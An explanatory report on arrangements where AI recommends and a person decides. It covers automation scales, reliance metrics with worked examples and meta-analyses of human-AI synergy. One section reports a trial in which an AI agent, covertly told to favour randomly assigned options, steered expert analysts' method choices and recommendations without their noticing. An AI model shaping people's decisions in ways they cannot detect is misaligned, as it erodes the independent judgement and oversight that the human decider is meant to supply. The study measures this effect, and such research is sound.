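# When AI recommends and a person decides: designing, measuring and testing the arrangement

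## What it means for AI to recommend and a person to decide

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes a decision on a case, and a person with the authority to settle that case accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Examples include radiologists who use software that reads scans, judges who see a risk assessment before they rule on bail, recruiters who receive a ranked list of applicants and officers who receive a list of proposed military targets. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine judgement, calls this arrangement "AI-as-advisor" and describes it as the dominant way to deploy predictive AI alongside human experts.

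In breast screening, a radiologist opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Software has already examined the image and suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a finding looks. She studies the image herself, considers the patient's history, chooses a category and signs the report. The image and the patient's details are the *case*. The suggested category is the *recommendation*, with or without a confidence figure or reasons, and it has no effect on the patient until someone acts on it. *Decision authority* is the radiologist's recognised right to settle the case, including the right to reject the recommendation. If she signs a different category from the one suggested, that is an *override*, even if the change is small. The *outcome* is what follows for the patient, such as a recall for a biopsy or a cancer that surfaces a year after an all-clear.

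The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with this arrangement in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested BI-RADS categories. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. They were free to choose another category, but the wrong suggestions still influenced their answers, so describing the arrangement takes more than stating who signs off.

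### Two neighbouring arrangements

The phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to be useful here. People apply it both to workers who label training data and to managers who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test, which is whether there would still be a decision if the person were removed. If there wouldn't, the person is a "gate". If the system decides by default and the person can only step in to stop or change the result, the person is a "switch". The radiologist is a gate, because there is no report without her signature. Someone who watches a dashboard while software blocks suspicious card payments is a switch. This is the first neighbour, in which the AI acts and a person monitors.

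The test applies to one decision at a time, so the same machine can meet it for some decisions and not for others. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. A hospital could also let its software reorder the reading queue without asking anybody. The radiologist would then be a gate for the diagnosis and at most a switch for the queue.

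Experts who advise on a system are not deciding unless they have the right to change its results. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

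The second neighbour is AI that only gathers or arranges information. Software that finds a patient's earlier scans and lines them up beside the new one proposes nothing. Scores are harder to classify. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. These categories did not themselves propose charging anyone, but observers whom the EDPS quotes found that the scores guided decisions on whether to charge a suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. A workable rule is that a score becomes a recommendation once a policy, a threshold or habit ties it to a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux cite, and affirmed that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

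### Scales and stages of automation

Engineers have long graded systems by how much they leave to the person. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten levels are worded differently in different sources. In the plain version on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, the computer offers no help at level 1, suggests many ways to do the task at level 2, puts them in order of priority at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Higher levels remove the veto and then the requirement to inform the person, until at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

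An arrangement in which AI recommends and a person decides is at level 4 or 5. A radiologist who reads the software's category and writes her own report is at level 4. If the software drafts the report and sends it once she clicks "approve", she is at level 5. The line between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6, and depends on what happens when the person does nothing. If the radiologist goes to lunch without responding, the report stays unsent at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

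Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the original report to guide design. The scale is therefore not advice on which level to pick. It also has a weakness for the purposes of this report, because it gives a whole system one number even when the system does several kinds of work.

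Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In breast screening, the machine captures the image and the software fetches earlier ones (acquisition). The software then marks regions that look suspicious (analysis) and proposes a category (selection). The radiologist makes the final selection, and hospital staff act on her report. Her authority therefore begins only after the software has determined which features of the image matter and how much weight each gets. The EDPS stresses that, in decision-support systems generally, what the user sees results from a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken.

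### Four outcomes

When a recommendation is either right or wrong and a person either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| The recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The person stops the error |

*Over-reliance* means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, as when a radiologist reports a malignant lump as benign because the software suggested it. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a recommendation that is right. *Under-use* means never consulting the system, or no longer consulting it, although it would help. It has no cell in the table because a radiologist who has switched the suggestions off can neither accept nor reject them.

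The field also has three older terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underutilisation of automation, which they traced most often to false alarms. It covers both under-reliance and under-use, which are worth distinguishing because a rejected recommendation appears in the case record, while an ignored system may leave no trace there. *Abuse* is when managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working with it.

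Two people using the same software in the same workplace could make opposite errors, one relying on it too little and the other too much. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, noted that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support and also reported both errors. They found that confident users tend to reject correct advice, while unsure users are more likely to accept incorrect advice.

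The table is simpler than most real work in two respects. It allows only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right one. BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a radiologist can reject a wrong one and sign another that is also wrong. The table also assumes there is a *ground truth*, a correct answer that somebody can eventually learn. A biopsy often supplies one, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

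Even so, the table shows why the person has to judge each recommendation. Accepting everything leaves the right-hand column empty, so she stops no errors, and rejecting everything discards all the good advice. To do better, she has to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, an ability called *discrimination*. *Beyond AI advice* identifies the need for this ability as the weak point of the whole design, because the person decides after seeing the AI's output and has to sort good advice from bad herself.

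### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists were studying this structure before AI gave the advice. They call it a *judge-advisor system*. One person, the judge, makes the final decision, and one or more advisers offer input that the judge may consider or ignore. The judge need not outrank the advisers and can simply be someone asking a friend for advice. The system differs from a committee, whose members decide jointly, because the judge alone has the final say.

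The standard experiment has three steps, and researchers now widely use it with AI as the adviser. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants first read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made the prediction again and rated their confidence again. The researchers could compare the two answers to compute several measures of reliance.

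The first answer in this design helps distinguish people who took the AI's advice from those who already agreed with it. Someone who moves from "no" to "yes" after the AI says "yes" has very probably taken the advice. A hospital that shows the software's category as soon as the image opens has no first answer on file, so it can't tell whether a radiologist whose signed report matches the suggestion took the advice or would have reached the same conclusion anyway. The table's over-reliance cell is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes both radiologists whom the software misled and those who would have missed the tumour unaided. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, explains only the errors of those who were misled.

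In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues examined 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found two distinct streams: laboratory experiments by behavioural researchers, and observational field studies of advice in organisations. Experiments can isolate the effect of advice, but they mostly leave out the queue, the supervisor and the fear of a lawsuit, which are much of the pressure on a person with decision authority.

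### Formal and real authority

Economists have a pair of terms for the gap between holding a decision and controlling it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior who holds the formal right and a subordinate who proposes projects. At the start neither knows which of several projects is any good, and some are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The superior studies the matter and learns the payoffs with probability E. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. A superior who has learned the payoffs picks her own favourite, worth B to her. One who has not approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is worth on average a fraction α of B, where α measures how closely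 their interests match. If g(E) is what the studying costs her, her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

The middle term covers the cases where the subordinate has real authority. As an invented example, suppose the superior can overrule the subordinate in all 100 cases, but learns enough to judge for herself in 20, while he learns enough in 90. She then follows his proposal in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) and uses her own judgement in 20. In the other 8, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

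The model is useful because it explains rubber-stamping without assuming that anyone is lazy. A superior who knows too little to choose better does well to approve the proposal. Aghion and Tirole then ask what puts her in that position, and their list includes overload, urgency and the presence of several superiors over one subordinate. They also point to timing, remarking that outside examiners who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved usually have to accept it. A radiologist with a long list and a few minutes per scan is in much the same position.

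*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the argument to AI, saying that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reaches a similar view of research teams, and adds that approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate in practice. In the original economic model, a main reason to delegate is that subordinates work harder when they know that nobody will overrule them. This reason does not apply to software, which does not work less hard after being overruled. The model's point about information does apply, since it requires only an adviser that knows more about the case than the person who signs.

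Places with the same formal rule seem to differ a good deal in how much real authority moves to the tool. In Durham, officers kept the final decision but frequently followed HART's recommendation, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias and a step towards "quasi-automation". That may be right, but frequent agreement alone doesn't establish it, because the officers may have independently reached the same judgement as the tool about many suspects. In courts, by contrast, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that risk tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. Those judges appear to have kept most of the real authority as well as the formal authority.

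### Why organisations keep a person in charge

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why policymakers might want a human in an automated process, and these cover most of the justifications organisations give. A person may catch the system's errors, correct its biases, or know something relevant that it lacks, such as what a patient mentioned on arrival. A person can also take over or shut the system down when it fails. Some decisions need a justification that those affected can accept, and some people believe that letting a machine decide someone's fate offends that person's dignity. Policymakers may also want someone to be accountable for the result. The law often requires a person to be involved. In the EU, many lawyers read the data-protection rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing" as requiring a person to approve the decision,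 and the AI Act has its own article on human oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that policymakers rarely say which of these jobs they want the person to do, and that until they specify this, nobody can assess whether adding the person has worked.

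## Measuring whether people follow the advice too much or too little

If the person's job is to catch the system's errors, someone has to check whether she follows its advice too much or too little. The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, but it doesn't show which recommendations people accept. Suppose a hospital's radiologists accept 79% of the software's suggestions, and the software is right 80% of the time. Although the two figures are close, the same acceptance rate could mean that the radiologists accepted nearly all the correct suggestions and few of the wrong ones, or that they rejected many correct ones and accepted most of the wrong ones.

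A match between the radiologist's decision and the advice also doesn't show that the advice had any effect, since the radiologist may have reached the same answer unaided. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system will perform well, although they are merely complying. Questionnaires about trust don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, either. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

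### The person's own answer comes first

In the judge-advisor procedure, the person answers each case unaided, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer. This lets the analyst distinguish being influenced by the recommendation from already agreeing with it. Once the ground truth is available, the analyst can sort every case by whether the person's first answer, the recommendation and the final answer were right.

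Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn these records into two rates:

- The *switching rate* concerns cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- The *keeping rate* concerns cases in which she started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her own answer.

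Schemmer and colleagues call these two rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Neither rate means much without the other. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion has a switching rate of 100% and a keeping rate of zero, and one who never looks at the suggestions has the reverse. To score high on both, a radiologist has to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing and may change how they treat the advice. Rates collected this way apply to workplaces that also ask first. They may look better than the true rates in a workplace where the suggestion appears as soon as the image opens. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) see asking first as partly an advantage. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they assume that the person has both made her own prediction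 and consulted the AI, since it is hard to say what reliance means for someone who has done only one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a patient for more tests, the person and the AI are both right in 600. Only the AI is right in 200, only the person is right in 100, and both are wrong in 100. Working alone, the person would score 70% and the AI 80%.

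Now suppose the person sees the AI's answers and responds at the rates Berger and colleagues measured. She switches to the AI's right answer 34% of the time when her own is wrong, and she keeps her own right answer 80% of the time when the AI's is wrong. Suppose also that she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 |
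| Only the AI right | 200 | 68 (she switches in 34%) |
| Only the person right | 100 | 80 (she keeps her answer in 80%) |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 748 |

Together they score 74.8%. This is augmentation, because she scored 70% without the advice, but not synergy, because the hospital would have done better to use the AI's answers unchanged. With perfect discrimination she would have picked the right side in all 300 disagreements and scored 90%. She would still have got the remaining 100 cases wrong, because she and the AI give the same wrong answer and nothing on the screen would prompt her to doubt it.

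Her acceptance rate in this example is 78.8%. It consists of the 700 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, the 68 in which she switched to right advice and 20 in which she switched to wrong advice. So the advice changed her answer only 88 times, and everything depends on where those 88 changes fell. If all of them had gone to right advice, she would have finished with 788 right answers. If all had gone to wrong advice, she would have finished with 612. The acceptance rate is identical in the two scenarios, and accuracy differs by almost 18 percentage points. (The best score equals the acceptance rate only by an accident of these numbers.)

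The two rates also show roughly how well she tells good advice from bad. She switched in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong, so she was somewhat more open to good advice than to bad. Someone who switched equally often but picked the cases at random would end up with about 729 right answers. Her judgment therefore added about 19 right answers per 1,000 cases, presumably far fewer than the hospital expected when it put her in charge.

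### What it takes to beat the AI alone

A short derivation shows why she fell short. Call *A* the number of cases in which only the AI is right and *P* the number in which only the person is right. Let *s* be the switching rate and *k* the keeping rate. The number of right answers is then

- with the AI alone: both right + A
- with person and AI together: both right + s × A + k × P

The cases in which both are right cancel out. The pair beats the AI when

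k × P > (1 − s) × A.

The left side counts the cases where she answers correctly despite wrong advice, and the right side counts the correct recommendations she rejects. The first count has to be larger than the second. In the example, the counts are 80 and 132, and the difference of 52 is the gap between 748 and 800.

The inequality also shows how the pair could improve. Training this radiologist to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would not be enough. Even if she never again gave up a right answer, she would keep her right answer in 100 cases where the AI was wrong and still reject right advice in 132, so the pair would do worse than the AI alone. If she instead resisted wrong advice as often as she does now but switched to right advice more than 60% of the time, the pair would do better than the AI. The acceptance rate did not show that her main problem is rejecting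 good advice.

To beat her unaided score, she needs the AI to correct more of her errors than it introduces, or s × A > (1 − k) × P. Here the left side is 68 and the right side is 20, so she meets the condition comfortably. The pair will therefore look like a success if an evaluation compares it only with the person alone. Including the AI alone will show that the pair scores five points lower than the AI.

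As the AI improves, the person has to accept a larger share of its right recommendations before she adds anything to its score. Suppose a new version is right in 94% of cases, while the person still manages 70% alone. Suppose also that, in 1,000 cases, only the AI is right in 260 and only the person in 20. With a keeping rate of 80%, she keeps 16 of her 20 right answers, so to improve on the AI's score she can reject no more than 15 of its 260. Her switching rate would have to rise from 34% to about 94%. Even with perfect discrimination, she could add only 20 right answers per 1,000 cases. Measuring her keeping rate with any confidence would also take a very large number of cases, because so few of them would count towards it.

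### What she could have known

An evaluator who only counts over-reliance and under-reliance would judge the same radiologist differently. She accepts the AI's answer in 120 of the 200 cases where it is wrong (60%) and rejects it in 132 of the 800 where it is right (16.5%). She would seem too trusting, although she would have scored higher by following the AI every time.

Guo and colleagues found that two ways of judging reliance contradict each other in published experiments. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But under the usual definition of good reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations.

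The 100 cases where both were wrong are part of the explanation. They make up most of the 120 accepted errors, and the advice didn't cause them. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving those cases out of their rates.

The other 20 cases, in which she changed a right answer to a wrong one, are harder to judge. The usual definition counts each as over-reliance, even if she had no way of knowing that the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right in nine out of ten cases of a certain kind, and nobody can tell which one it will get wrong. The best anyone can do is follow it in all ten, yet the definition would still count the tenth as her mistake. A manager who acted on that count would teach her to reject this kind of advice more often, and her results would get worse.

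Guo and colleagues compare the real person with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. She sees the case, the person's own first answer, the AI's recommendation and any explanation. She also knows how often the AI and the person are right in cases like this one, and she chooses the answer with the better expected result. She still gets some cases wrong because she can't know the outcome in advance.

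The method needs a few quantities. The *reliance level* is the probability that the final answer is the AI's, counting only cases in which the AI and the person initially disagreed:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer).

The *rational baseline* is the better of the scores that the AI and the person each achieve alone. The *rational benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker, who can choose between the AI's answer and the person's case by case. The difference between benchmark and baseline, written Δ, is the most that the pair could gain from working together, given the information they have.

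To illustrate the method, suppose that scar tissue from earlier surgery tends to cause errors in the AI's readings, and that whether the patient has such scar tissue is the only clue to who is right when the radiologist and the AI disagree.

| Disagreements | Cases | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scar tissue | 200 | 160 | 40 | Follow the AI |
| Scar tissue | 100 | 40 | 60 | Keep own answer |

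The rational decision-maker follows the AI when there is no scar tissue and keeps the person's answer when there is. She gets 160 cases right without scar tissue and 60 with it, plus the 600 that the AI and the person both got right, for a total of 820. The baseline is 800, the AI's score, so Δ is only 20 cases. Nobody working with this information could have reached the 900 that perfect discrimination would give.

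Her appropriate reliance level is 200 out of 300, or 67%. The real radiologist followed the AI much too rarely, in 88 of the 300 disagreements, or 29%. Guo and colleagues say a person "under-relies" when her overall level is below the appropriate one, which is different from rejecting a single correct recommendation.

The next step separates two sources of loss. Imagine a rational decision-maker who may follow the AI only 88 times, as often as the real radiologist did, but who can choose where. She would spend all 88 on cases without scar tissue, where the AI is strongest, and finish with about 753 right answers. The real radiologist got 748. Her total distance from the benchmark therefore divides as follows:

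- *Reliance loss*, from following the AI at the wrong rate: 820 − 753 = 67 cases.
- *Discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong places: 753 − 748 = 5 cases.

Almost all of the loss comes from how rarely she follows the AI. She was already choosing when to follow it about as well as anyone could with the information she had. If the hospital had measured the same records against the unattainable 900, it would have attributed 40 cases to poor discrimination and might have bought a training course in spotting bad advice.

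Guo and colleagues divide each loss by Δ so that researchers can compare studies with different tasks and scoring. They also insist on measuring loss in scores rather than as distance from the ideal reliance rate. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level from 0% to 100% would produce the same poor score, so calling 80% far too high would make no sense. Whether someone follows the AI matters little when the two are about equally likely to be right and a lot when one is much more reliable, but a count of wrong acceptances gives both cases equal weight. Researchers can also set the scoring to give a missed cancer more weight than a needless recall, which they can't do with a plain accuracy figure.

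Each kind of loss suggests different remedies. A person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is in general may need to see its results on cases held back from training. One who can't tell how likely it is to be right on a particular case may benefit from cognitive forcing or better explanations. A person may also judge the odds correctly and still not make the expected choice, perhaps because she doesn't understand what the different outcomes are worth or because the evaluator assumed the wrong values. For example, a radiologist who dreads missing a cancer may recall more patients than the benchmark prescribes, and the benchmark isn't obviously more trustworthy than her judgment.

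Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and found in each one specific sources of loss that the original interpretation had left out. The method is harder to use outside the laboratory, where researchers no longer know everything the person saw. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, for example, and if the records omit what she learned, the calculated benchmark will be lower than the best performance she could have achieved. An evaluator also needs enough cases of each kind to estimate how often the AI is right in them. Most hospitals could start with the two rates, which require only the first answer, the recommendation, the final answer and the correct answer, and use the benchmark when they have to decide what to fix.

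### What researchers have measured so far

The literature offers several ready-made standards for measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies from 2018 to 2025, and 22 of the 729 results met their conditions, chiefly that the study tested people on decisions with AI and measured appropriate reliance from their behavior. They excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their answers, because none of these figures measures whether the reliance was appropriate.

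Even the 22 studies did not agree on what appropriate reliance is. The review sorts them into three views of the concept, two with ten studies each and one with two, and describes the field's measures as fragmented. Two studies that both report better reliance may therefore be using different definitions of it. Before comparing their results, a reader has to check the formula each one used, especially whether it accounts for the person's first answer. The studies agreed more on procedure. Twenty asked people to answer before seeing the advice and again afterward, while four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

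The review's mix of participants is more worrying for an organisation with expert staff. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and only two tested people with knowledge of the domain or of AI. Seven of the studies simulated the AI's answers, which lets researchers control its errors but may not reproduce the mistakes of a real system. Rates such as 34% and 80% illustrate the arithmetic, but it would be rash to assume them for radiologists or judges, who know more about their cases and have more to lose.

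The studies also don't point to a dependable fix. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which changing the design to improve reliance had a positive effect, five in which it had a negative effect and six in which it had no explicit effect. Because definitions vary so much, the tally can't show which designs work, but it suggests that an organisation should measure its own people's reliance before and after any change.

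### Decisions with no single right answer

All of these measures except Guo and colleagues' reliance level depend on ground truth. Without it, an analyst cannot say that a recommendation was wrong, so over-reliance, the two rates and the rational benchmark have no meaning. The reliance level can still be measured because it needs only the first answer, the recommendation and the final answer. Many decisions that organisations leave to people have no ground truth. For example, a hiring manager has to decide how much weight to give experience relative to talent, and a child-protection team has to decide how to weigh a family's privacy against a small risk.

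*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measures an AI's influence on decisions between two defensible options by randomising which one the AI recommends. People who use their own judgement should choose an option as often when the AI recommends it as when it doesn't, so any difference comes from the AI. Anthropic published its own summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026.

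The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. Each analyst had data on the farms and about an hour's help from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

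On the way to the recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
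| Which farms to cover | The whole membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026, a German article on the trial).

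On the four choices about method, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report this as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

Many of the analysts may have had no view of their own until the agent offered one. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. It is reasonable for people without a view to adopt one from an adviser with a sensible argument. It is more telling that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other. This rate is the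 trial's nearest equivalent to the reliance level γ, which was 29% in the worked example. Analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed, so little of this was ordinary changing of minds. IT之家 adds that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent leaned towards it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had much less data on this point and cannot show whether the effect is real. The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was not significant either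 (p = 0.110).

The analysts may have lost control of the decision that mattered. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the randomly assigned leans on method alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Because the board had set a threshold, a choice of measure or method that pushed the estimate across it could largely settle the recommendation. An organisation that records only whether staff override the final recommendation would miss this kind of influence. The exploratory analysis was not part of the registered tests, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but the mechanism is plausible.

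The analysts' own accounts were a poor guide to the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, since people who find an argument convincing usually repeat it without saying where they heard it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence. Confidence is no better an indicator, since KIberblick reports that analysts who followed the agent every time were just as sure of their recommendation as the rest.

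By the standards of the worked example, nothing went wrong. Both options were defensible, so following the agent did not reduce accuracy, much as any level of reliance scores the same when two advisers are equally good. People who used the agent also did better than people who worked without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes rather than 90.

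That comparison is less reliable than the rest of the trial. All 50 participants had an agent, and the coin flips decided only which way it leaned, not who worked without one. IT之家 doesn't explain how the group without AI was formed. If its members differed in skill or motivation, those differences explain some of the gap. Still, a fall from 55% to 6% is large, and a reviewer can identify the errors involved. An organisation might well get cleaner work while losing much of the independent judgement it thinks it is paying for.

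The loss matters most when many people consult the same system. Fifty analysts working alone would probably make these choices differently, and readers could see from their disagreements that the answer depended on judgement. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs in a check where it was not assigned a lean. If every team in a field follows the agent, they will all seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. According to IT之家, the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

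Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary assistant may argue less one-sidedly. The study used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. People who have spent a decade in a field probably hold firmer views about what to measure in it. The team also registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which is a flaw but is unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points.

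An organisation can use the same design for its own judgement calls. Where its experts agree that two options are both acceptable, it can randomise which one the system recommends and compare the decisions that follow. Where randomising would be improper, as it often would be with a real defendant or child, it can ask for the person's view before the system gives its own and count how often the person's view changes. Both methods show how far the person's judgement, rather than the system's, determined the decisions, but not whether the decisions were good. The organisation can also check individual cases with the rule Turner applies to his own analyses. Before signing, he wants to be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives.

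## Deciding whether a person should have the final say

To decide whether a radiologist should have the final say on an AI's recommendations, an organisation has to compare three results on the same cases: the radiologist alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Knowing how she responds to the recommendations is not enough. Many evaluations leave out the AI-alone result, which makes the arrangement look better than it is, as the 1,000-case example showed.

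*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which leaving it out would have been badly misleading. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
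| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Only the bird task shows synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together scored higher than either did alone. On the reviews, the AI would have scored four points more without the person. Comparing the pair only with the person alone makes the reviews look like the better place to use the AI, because it raised scores by 14 points there and by 9 on the birds.

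Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Part of this pattern could also arise if people simply tend to keep their own answers, which loses little accuracy when they are usually right but a lot when the AI is usually right. But that habit can't explain the whole bird result, because to get from 81% to 90% accuracy, participants had to correct at least nine of the 19 errors they would otherwise have made in every 100 pictures.

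The comparison is fair only if each side works as it would in practice. If the hospital's software never receives the patient's history, the hospital should test the software without the history but let the radiologist see it. The hospital should also count cases that the software can't process.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A much larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is one comparison between two ways of doing a task.

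Hedges' *g* expresses each comparison as the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means that people with AI average about five marks more than people without it. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool accuracy, speed and quality ratings. The drawback is that a hospital can't tell from *g* alone how many extra cancers it would find.

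| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Together, against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found augmentation without synergy, and they share almost no studies. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. The loss looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the margins of error overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so the figures don't show that it has grown.

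The last row has the weakest support in the newer analysis, because fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those 54 experiments may differ from the rest. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly high, because the analysts pick the better performer after seeing the scores, while an organisation has to pick in advance.

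Results vary a great deal around the average. Almost all of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and three features seem to explain some of it.

- *Relative strength.* In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both partners when the person was the stronger one (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In 2026, people gained much more from AI that was better than they were, which is augmentation and says nothing about synergy.
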